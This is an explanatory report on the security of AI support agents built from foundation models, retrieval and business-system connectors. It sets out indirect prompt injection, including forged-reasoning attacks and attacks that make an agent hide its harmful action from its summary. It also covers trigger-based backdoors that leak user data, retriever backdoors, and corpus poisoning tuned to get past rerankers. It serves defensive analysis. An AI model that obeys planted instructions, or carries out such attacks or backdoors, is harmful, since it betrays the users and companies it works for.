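# Security risks of joining foundation models, retrieval and agents with access to business systems

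## How a chained agent application is built

A chained agent application is software in which the output of one part, such as an AI model or a document search, becomes the input of the next. Companies build these applications for work that used to pass between people and several business systems, such as answering support requests. A foundation model reads and writes the text, a retrieval layer finds documents for it, and connectors send its requests to backend systems. These systems, such as Atlassian's ticket tracker Jira and the customer database Salesforce, hold a company's records or carry out its actions. The security of the combined application needs separate study because it processes text from many authors, some of them strangers to the company, while holding the company's permissions.

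### The parts

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which others build applications. The foundation models discussed here are all language models. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a few developers usually train such models on very large collections of data, and many other organisations adapt them. So the company that runs an application has rarely trained the model inside it. The company steers the model with a system prompt, which is text in ordinary language that describes the task. The application places this text before the rest of the model's input.

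A model's knowledge is limited to its training data, which rarely includes a company's internal documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a request and places them in the model's input before it answers. The searchable collection of documents is called the corpus, and the software that stores, indexes, ranks and fetches them is called the retrieval layer. The retrieval layer splits the documents into passages in advance and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its text. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a question arrives, the retrieval layer computes its embedding and returns the *k* passages with the nearest embeddings, where the developer sets *k*.

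In its older form RAG is a fixed sequence of one search and one answer. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, contrast this with agentic RAG, where search is a tool that the model calls when it chooses, in words of its own, and can call again after reading the results. They write the model's working memory at step *t* as *M*ₜ. The model picks its next action *a*ₜ with a probability π(*a*ₜ | *M*ₜ), which depends on everything in that memory, and whatever the action brings back, *o*ₜ, joins the memory in turn:

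*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ}

A passage the model fetched at the second step can still affect what it does at the fifth, unless the application prunes or summarises the context as it goes.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading their results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agent does this on behalf of a human user, who states the task in everyday language without specifying the steps.

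The agent reaches each backend system through a connector, which consists of software and credentials. Developers used to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and data source. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard to replace that work (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls MCP the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

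The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application itself, and it opens one client for each server. Each server presents a system's functions as tools, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Under this architecture, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or the traffic of other servers. The host keeps the full history, combines what the servers return and enforces the boundaries between them.

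### One request from ticket to reply

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and runs a support assistant. The assistant reads incoming Jira tickets, searches the internal wiki, looks up the customer in Salesforce, and then drafts or sends a reply. At the start of a shift, a support employee signs in, authorises the connection to Salesforce and starts the assistant on the ticket queue. A customer then submits a ticket saying that the invoice export has failed since the last update and asking whether her contract includes phone support.

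The customer wrote that text, and anyone else who can reach the support form could also put text before the assistant. The assistant fetches the ticket through the Jira connector. Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* describes two ways for a connector to sign in. With OAuth, a person approves the access in a browser, and the connector then works with that person's permissions. An API token is a secret string that stands in for a login, so nobody needs to be present. As of June 2026, Atlassian offered the tools for Jira Service Management, its help-desk product, only with a token, so the support assistant uses one. Atlassian logs the tool, action and user for every tool call, but with a token the user may be a service account, in which case the log entry doesn't identify the employee the assistant was working for.

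Next, the model writes a search query and the retrieval layer returns a few wiki passages. Employees wrote these passages over several years, mostly for one another. The indexing software read the wiki under its own account, which in this company can open every page. The company's configuration determines whether the retrieval layer then withholds pages that the support employee could not open herself. The retrieval layer logs the query and the passage identifiers.

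The application now combines the system prompt from the company's developers, the tool descriptions supplied partly by Atlassian and Salesforce, the customer's ticket, and the wiki passages written by employees into the model's input. Markers may separate the pieces, but the model receives them as one text, and NIST notes that language models have no separate channels for data and instructions. This step involves no system outside the application, so no permission check takes place, and the only full record of what the model read is the one the application keeps, if any.

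From this input, the model produces a short structured request instead of an answer. The request names the Salesforce look-up tool and gives the customer's email address as its argument. It is still only text, composed by the model but influenced to some degree by everyone who wrote part of the input. The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. It also says that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should show users a tool's inputs before sending them and log its use. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement, so a host can follow the protocol without asking for any confirmation. The invented company has turned off confirmation for look-ups because employees would save little time if they had to approve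 each one.

The connector turns the request into a call, which the assistant makes with delegated authority, meaning permissions it uses on behalf of a user or an organisation. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, every call through its hosted MCP servers runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, down to single fields and records, and Salesforce does not allow service accounts on this route. An administrator can restrict the agent to a read-only server, but Salesforce's wider set of tools can also create, update and delete records. The support employee may open any customer's account, because any customer might write in, so the assistant may also open any account, even though this ticket concerns only one customer.

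Salesforce logs the operation, the type of data and the time under the employee's name, with a category that distinguishes Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic from her own clicks. Salesforce does not receive the ticket or the wiki passages that led to the call. According to the MCP maintainers, the protocol has kept no session between requests since the July 2026 version. The same task has left one trace under a service account at Atlassian and another under a named person at Salesforce, and an investigator would need the host's log to connect them.

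Salesforce returns the customer's record, which includes her contract level, a renewal date and notes. Sales staff typed the notes, and the customer supplied a few of the other fields. The host adds all of it to the model's input and the loop starts again. Under the specification, clients should validate results before passing them on, and a server can publish a schema, a formal description of the expected fields, for that purpose. This check can confirm that a field contains text, but not who wrote it.

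The model then writes a reply that gives a workaround from the wiki and confirms that the contract includes telephone support. In draft mode, the text waits in the ticket until the employee has read it. In sending mode, the assistant calls one more tool, the service account posts the text as a comment, and Jira emails it to the customer in the company's name. Jira keeps the comment and a log entry. The reply is an intended outbound channel, meaning a way for data to leave the application.

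### Trust boundaries and the attack surface

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts that should be trusted to different degrees. The support assistant has at least six such boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why the degree of trust changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket → model's input | The customer's words | Anyone can open a ticket |
| Wiki → model's input | Passages from the corpus | Many employees can edit pages, and the indexing account can read all of them |
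| Model's output → tool call | A request in text form | The model composed it from the words of every author in its input |
| Connector → backend system | Delegated authority | The permissions cover far more than the ticket at hand |
| Backend system → model's input | Contents of records | Staff and customers both filled in the fields |
| Reply → outside world | Company data | The company cannot take it back |

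*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), another survey, draws a similar map. For the third row, it treats the model, in classical security terms, as an untrusted code generator whose output something else must check before anything runs. But it counts the indexing pipeline and the stores of proprietary documents as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. That is reasonable for a vetted corpus, but less so for a wiki that most of the staff can edit, which is what the support assistant uses.

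Christodorescu and colleagues argue that because the model decides what an agent does next, it becomes a central part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone intended it, even though its behaviour is probabilistic. They also find that decision and action are not clearly separated, because the model may emit tool calls directly, with no stable layer in between at which to enforce a rule.

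Some of these boundaries are recent. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary that sells integration software, says that agents working with Salesforce data used to run inside Salesforce, within a single trust boundary and under its permissions and audit trail. An agent on another platform can now fetch an account from Salesforce and then call an unrelated system in the same workflow. The support assistant, with its wiki and Jira queue, is one of these newer agents.

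NIST's security glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For the support assistant, this includes the ticket form, the editable wiki pages, the free-text fields in Salesforce, the tool descriptions, the credentials in the connectors and the outgoing reply. In joint guidance with other cyber agencies, issued in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate also counts tools, external data sources and memory as parts of one interconnected surface.

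Much of what enters at these points is untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the organisation, or without authority over the task, could have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The attacker does not need to log in to the application. According to NIST, the attacker only needs to be able to change a document, page or message that the model will later read, and the person harmed is often the user the model was working for. A model may follow the hidden instructions because it receives them in the same stream of text as its legitimate ones.

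Tickets sometimes contain legitimate instructions. A customer who asks for an answer in French has written an instruction into untrusted content, and a good assistant follows it. Tool descriptions also come from outside and are meant to direct the model's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from an injection by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Changing the language is still part of answering this customer, but a request for another customer's record falls outside that task, whoever makes it.

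### Answering and acting

With the same model and wiki but no connectors, an assistant could only suggest answers. The employee would paste in the ticket, read the suggested answer, then open Salesforce, check the contract and write to the customer herself. A bad suggestion would have no effect on the business systems or the customer unless she acted on it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses this difference to separate systems that provide advice or outputs from agentic systems, which carry out actions over time towards a goal, within constraints and permissions that people have set.

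Connectors move the support assistant across that line, and how far depends only partly on whether it drafts or sends replies. In sending mode, the model's reply reaches the customer before any employee has read it. In draft mode, an employee reviews the reply before it is sent, but by then the assistant has already searched the wiki and queried Salesforce under her name, and she sees only the draft that resulted.

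## What the foundation model contributes to the risk

### One sequence of tokens

In the support assistant, the model reads a customer's ticket and then decides which Salesforce record to fetch. Whether a hostile ticket could steer that decision depends on how well the model distinguishes text from different authors. The model receives all of that text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the end, and repeats until it has written a reply or a tool call.

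Applications mark the parts of the token sequence a model reads with role tags, special tokens that label the text after them as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train models to follow a ranking of these roles, called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use text from a tool as information without following instructions in it. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and no separate mechanism checks where a command came from before it can affect the output. The model has only learned from examples to respond differently to text with different labels.

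### Role confusion

In ordinary conversations, the label and the style of a text nearly always agree. For example, text with a user tag also reads like a question or a request. A model could therefore learn to rely on either cue. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested which cue prevails when the two conflict.

They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the tag from the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. Because the passages were the same under all five tags, the probe could learn only what the tag itself changes inside the model. If *h*ₜ stands for the internal numbers at token *t*, the probe's output for the user role is

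P(user | *h*ₜ)

A high value means that the model represents the token much as it represents text with a user tag.

The researchers first tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes its reasoning under a separate tag before it answers, on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning text an average score of 85% as reasoning. The score was 83% when they removed every tag and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's, and in that last case the same text scored only 2% as user text. They found a similar pattern in 200 real conversations across four open models. When they relabelled user-written text as tool output, it still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never above 20% as tool output. A Jira ticket reaches the support assistant in this form, with a tool tag around words that read like a person's request.

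Ye and colleagues then tested behaviour by asking an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the target model's style, success rose to between 56% and 70% on all of them. In a related test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style but keep the argument reduced success from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument can't explain much of the effect.

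The result also holds for injections without forged reasoning. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe gave the command its lowest scores as user text, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. The probe produced these scores before the agent generated any tokens.

This is good evidence that role tags do not form a reliable boundary inside the models that Ye and colleagues probed. Those models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work. Rewording a text can also change more than its style. The correlation between probe scores and attack success held when the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text, but it does not prove causation. It is still unknown whether every kind of injection works through role confusion.

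### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers encountered a similar flaw in the 1990s with SQL, a language for querying databases. If a web application pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database execute it. Developers eventually learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

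In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but both methods try to impose a distinction on a technology that has none. Security staff often expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, and he argues that this expectation is dangerous.

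He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the classical term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but in his view a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that whoever controls its input may gain control of its tools, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

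His argument concerns current models, and he qualifies it with "may." Ye and colleagues regard a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem, so a better design remains possible. Even perfect separation would leave some cases unsettled for a support assistant. An SQL database never has to execute any part of what a visitor types into a name field, but the assistant should follow some instructions in a customer's message, such as a legitimate request for an answer in French.

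### How often attackers hijack current models

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on who designs the attacks. In an early demonstration by NIST in January 2025, the rate against an agent rose from 11% with known attacks to 81% with new ones, even though the model was the same.

The security company Gray Swan has since run a public competition with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered using tools, coding and operating graphical interfaces. In each, the attacker controlled part of a single outside source, such as an email or a file, while the agent worked on a legitimate task. An attack generally succeeded only if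 the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent checking a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and attacks on Opus in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use, the setting closest to the support assistant, at a rate of 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a model's general capability and its resistance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

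They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the replayed attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker whose attack has beaten a strong model can therefore have a fair chance of success without knowing which model a company uses.

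These percentages could overstate or understate the real risk. Attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, unlike a stranger filling in a support form. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, every trial counts as an attempt, including the roughly three quarters that participants never submitted for judging. The rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and a company would be harmed by those actions whether or not the reply revealed them.

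Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also opened a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents in software that developers ship.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's models, the August figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the October figure comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI reported the October figure as 97.13% robustness, which is an attack success rate of 2.87%. "Thinking" means the model writes out reasoning before it acts, and "safeguards"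 are protections the developer adds around the model.

| Model, date of figures (2026) | Test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, thinking on, no safeguards | 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, thinking on, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
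| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, thinking on | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect injection, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 appears at both ends of the table, so a single figure for "Claude" or "GPT" would mean little. Direct attacks, where the user types the malicious instruction, are now much less successful than indirect ones, where the instruction is hidden in content that the agent processes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The support assistant is exposed to indirect attacks whenever it opens a ticket.

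Published comparisons of Anthropic's more recent models show the same trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included, but also says that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

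Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be more resistant still. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on the model. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attacks succeeded against models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that finding, but one working attack is enough to show that the model is not immune.

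### What falling rates establish

Much of the evidence suggests that newer models resist attacks far better, and that the model's share of the risk is therefore shrinking. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. According to OpenAI results reported by The Hacker News (2026), a class of direct attacks that use forged reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who copies a published attack into a support ticket will now usually fail, and success takes more skill or more attempts than it did a year ago.

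The rates are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injections that work, and ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%. Judging GPT-5.1 by the human result would therefore have greatly overestimated its resistance, much as the 11% figure was misleading in NIST's test. The competition's rates may be an upper bound for attackers with the participants' skills, but a stronger attacker can exceed them under the same rules. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's later models resist GPT-Red much better, which is more informative than a high score on a fixed list of old attacks.

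Knowing why the rates fell would settle the matter. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model might resist an injected command. It might correctly represent the command as text from a tool, and its resistance should then carry over to wording the developers never anticipated. Or it might have learned to recognise the patterns of known attacks, so an attacker can look for a pattern that training missed. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models they studied relied on recognising known patterns. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement against forged reasoning fits either explanation, because a model that had only learned to distrust this type of forgery would show the same drop. Researchers could find out by applying role probes to the newer models, but they would need access to the models' internal states.

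The published percentages also describe test environments. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in a working product. That probability depends on how often someone attacks, what the agent can reach, and how many outside texts it reads. Even a small rate of successful attacks adds up over many requests. Developers also differ in how they report prompt injection. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered it in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, while Anthropic separated its results by type of environment. A buyer cannot rank the two companies' models from those cards.

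In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", though it expected the practical risk to keep falling. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. A company can expect a newer model to fail less often, but should still design its connectors assuming the model will sometimes fail.

### The model as a supplied component

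An injection misleads a model that its developer trained in good faith. Companies also have to consider whether the model itself is what its supplier says it is. Many download an open model that someone else has fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular kind of work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker does the fine-tuning.

Zhang and Pei trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The triggers were combinations of ordinary professional terms that a user in the right field would eventually type without suspecting anything. Once triggered, the agent retrieved stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker's server through tool calls that resembled normal searches, while still answering the question. The server's responses could also steer the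 conversation so that the user disclosed more. They report that the attack worked across several professional fields, model designs and defence configurations.

This was possible because the organisation had installed a model from an untrustworthy source, and the agent could read stored private data and send requests to outside servers. A strict list of permitted connections reduces the risk, and Zhang and Pei note that centrally hosted services with such lists fall outside their main scenario. They tested stored conversations and user profiles, so their results do not measure the danger to a Salesforce database. However, the results do show that a company running an acceptance test with sample questions will see normal behaviour unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Screening tickets for malicious instructions will not help either, because the harmful behaviour is already in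 the model.

A company that uses a hosted model from a large developer avoids downloading one from an anonymous source, but it can inspect less. The model runs on the developer's computers, so customers see only its inputs and outputs. They cannot run a role probe, which needs the internal numbers *h*ₜ. Dziemian and colleagues add that leading providers typically do not show users the model's raw reasoning either. Customers can test how the model behaves, but they have to rely on the developer's account for the rest.

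Such tests apply to one version of a model under one set of settings. OpenAI replaced the model in Atlas's browser agent after its own testers found a new class of injections. The change was an improvement, and OpenAI announced it, but anyone who had tested the earlier agent then had results for a model no longer in use. An update can also make a particular weakness worse, as Anthropic's remark about Opus 5.5 indicates. Even the effect of a single setting is hard to predict. The open model Kimi K2 resisted the competition's replayed attacks somewhat better with thinking on, while Opus 4.8 did slightly better with thinking off in Anthropic's browser tests with safeguards. If a provider changes the version or the settings without notice, the customer may find out only when the assistant behaves differently.

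A dispute in June 2026 showed how little customers can verify about a hosted model. Anthropic had placed hidden limits on some uses of Claude Fable 5, disclosed them in the system card, and withdrew them within 48 hours. The limits affected about 0.03% of queries. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the suspicion would do more damage than the limits, because any user who got an odd answer about machine learning could now wonder whether the model had been deliberately limited. The limits had nothing to do with prompt injection, but a company investigating a strange tool call by its support assistant would have the same problem, because it could not tell from the output alone whether the cause was a hostile ticket, an ordinary error or a change by the supplier.

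## What the retrieval layer contributes to the risk

The support assistant's model reads only the few passages of the company wiki that the retrieval layer selects for each search. Nothing in those passages proves who wrote them, whether they are current or who may read them. The retrieval layer may therefore fetch text that an attacker planted, which threatens the integrity of the answer, or genuine text that the person asking has no right to see, which threatens confidentiality.

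### From document to model input

During ingestion, the first step, indexing software copies documents out of the systems where people wrote them. If it copies the text without the author, the date and the list of permitted readers, the later steps have no basis for treating one page differently from another. The copy can also be out of date, because when an employee corrects a wiki page, the index keeps the old version until the software next reads the page.

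The software then splits each document into passages. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that large passages can blur the central point and small ones can lose their meaning. If a split separates a procedure on a wiki page from the warning that it is obsolete, the model may receive only the procedure. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) points out that larger passages can keep a planted false account coherent, while small, overlapping ones can give a single planted claim several chances of being fetched.

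A second AI model, often from a different supplier, computes the embeddings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers for each passage. An embedding model can carry a backdoor, just as a foundation model can. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes TrojanRAG, an attack in which the attacker trains the retriever to return chosen documents whenever a question contains a trigger.

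The retrieval layer most often measures how close a passage is to a query by cosine similarity. If *E*(*q*) is the embedding of the query and *E*(*d*) that of a passage, then

sim(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*d*)‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

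Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the assistant's query about the failed invoice export had the embedding (4, 3), which has length 5. The first passage below has the embedding (12, 5), with length 13, so its similarity to the query is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97.

| Passage (invented) | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known export error and workaround | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
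| Release notes for the last update | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Phone support by contract level | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| Office parking rules | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

With *k* = 2, the model receives the first two passages. If someone adds a page with the embedding (15, 8), its similarity is 84/85, or about 0.99. The new page takes first place and the release notes drop out. The formula gives this result whether the new page is correct, mistaken or malicious, because it measures only how closely the text matches the query.

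Many retrieval layers add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates before the final selection. If *k*, the number of passages selected, is small, one bad passage can displace much of the genuine evidence. Increasing *k* lets through more passages of every kind. The application then pastes the selected passages into the model's input, where role tags do not reliably separate them from the rest of the input.

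### Who can write to the corpus

Corpus poisoning means planting text in the searchable collection to influence later answers. The attacker needs some way to write to the collection, and *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) lists three: editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared repository, and compromising an outside source that feeds the corpus. A support organisation has many such openings, especially if it also indexes resolved tickets so that the assistant can learn from past cases.

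| Writer | Route into the corpus | What the writer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer or stranger | Tickets and web forms that the company later indexes | Access to the support form |
| Supplier | Emails, manuals and attachments filed in shared folders | A business contact |
| Employee or contractor | Wiki pages | An ordinary login |
| Operator of an outside source | Pages or feeds that the indexing software imports | Control of that source |

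A hostile ticket normally affects the assistant only when it handles that ticket. Once the same text is in the corpus, any employee's search can retrieve it, possibly months later. A passage that states the wrong refund policy can mislead the assistant even without a hidden instruction, and so can a legitimate page that is out of date.

### Whether a search returns the planted text

A planted passage has no effect until a search returns it. Many tests of indirect prompt injection skip this step and place the malicious text directly in the model's input. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this step on 11 public search benchmarks, which contain from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. They took 100 questions from each benchmark, added one malicious document per question, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results.

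A document that contained only the malicious instruction never appeared in the retrieved results on any benchmark. When the researchers tuned the document to a specific question, it appeared almost every time on most benchmarks and roughly 80% to 90% of the time on the two hardest. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding service. The researchers also compared eight embedding models on one benchmark of financial questions, and the larger and newer models were no more resistant to the attack than the rest.

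The size of the corpus made no visible difference to these results. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, because the planted document had to match it better than the fifth-best of them. On the MS MARCO benchmark, the similarity of that fifth document reached 0.82 where the attack failed, against an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. It should therefore be harder to plant text on a subject that the company's wiki covers thoroughly than on one that nobody has documented.

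Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the question and could query the embedding model. Text tuned on one small open model reached the top five results in only 10% of cases when the target used OpenAI's model, but text tuned on OpenAI's model did so in an average of 74% of cases across the models tested. They tested only search by embedding. Rerankers and hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keywords, might have stopped some of the attacks.

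The finding that untuned text is never fetched applies to text that has little to do with the question. For each of 921 questions, Korn planted one ordinary passage, written to give a plausible wrong answer but not tuned for retrieval. A single search for ten passages returned the planted one about 61.5% of the time. An attacker who wants to misinform the assistant therefore needs less skill than one who wants to give it orders, because a passage that answers a question resembles that question even without tuning, unlike a bare command to an AI model.

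Older results on poisoning look more alarming than they should. PoisonedRAG, an attack Zou and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, planted five texts per question and produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Korn objects that the model received only five passages, so the planted texts could be all the evidence it had. The tests also left out parts of a realistic retrieval layer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added document splitting and reranking, and PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o on one set of questions fell from 88% to 13%.

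Rerankers seem to help even without security training. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put all candidates into a common form, then applied a reranker trained only on harmless documents. With a small open model writing the answers, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. The researchers attribute this to the reranker's closer reading, which can detect that a passage is incoherent.

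Both teams then wrote planted text designed to get past the reranker, and the protection largely disappeared. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 92% of the time in the test where PoisonedRAG had fallen to 13%, and it still succeeded roughly 65% to 86% of the time against four published defences. They assumed an attacker who had open models similar to the target's reranker or could see its scores. A stranger filling in a support form usually can't see those scores. So a reranker is worth having against copied attacks, but a company shouldn't rely on it against someone who has studied its search system.

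*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much the attacker needs to know. The researchers added five planted documents per question to two scientific corpora, amounting to 0.10% to 0.14% of each. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by 40% to 62% with three older search methods. With a modern embedding model, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for 98.8% to 100% of the questions.

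Those documents targeted the full question, but knowing part of it was often sufficient. For 162 longer questions, documents based on only two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the significant words, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. Many customers ask support about the same few faults, so an attacker could easily guess the outline of a question and would rarely need its exact wording.

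Sung and colleagues also tried to filter out documents that overlapped too closely with the query. A filter strict enough to remove every planted document targeting the full question also halved ranking quality on one of the corpora when there was no attack, because useful documents overlap with queries too.

Their study covers only retrieval, but for an attack to succeed, the model must also follow the planted instructions. *SearchInject* (2026) records exposure when a planted page enters the model's input, and a confirmed hijack only when the model visibly carries out the planted task. Chang and colleagues tested both steps with agents searching a real archive of company email, using one planted email for each of ten ordinary questions. The tuned email reached the agent in nearly every run. A single agent running on GPT-4o then sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in more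 than 90% of runs, but ran the attacker's code in only 2% to 4%. In an application with several cooperating agents, the code ran and copied out secret login keys in up to 80% of runs.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably follow the instructions in the planted email much less often. But replacing GPT-4o would not prevent the first half of the attack, the retrieval of the email, because the embedding model and the ranking determine what is fetched before the foundation model reads any of it.

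### Fetching what the asker may not read

The similarity formula contains no term for permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the set of documents that a secure search may return to user *u* as

{*d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and *P* is the company's access policy. Without the second condition, the search returns the best match no matter whom it belongs to. The support assistant's indexing account can open every wiki page, so an innocent query about contract terms could bring back the legal department's notes on a dispute. Nobody has to attack anything for this to happen.

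Arceo and Narsing tested retrieval with and without a permission check, using three invented departments that shared one index and each had 100 documents on partly overlapping subjects. Without the check, 98% to 100% of queries for another department's material returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. The test was small and artificial, and it did not measure how often companies leave the check out.

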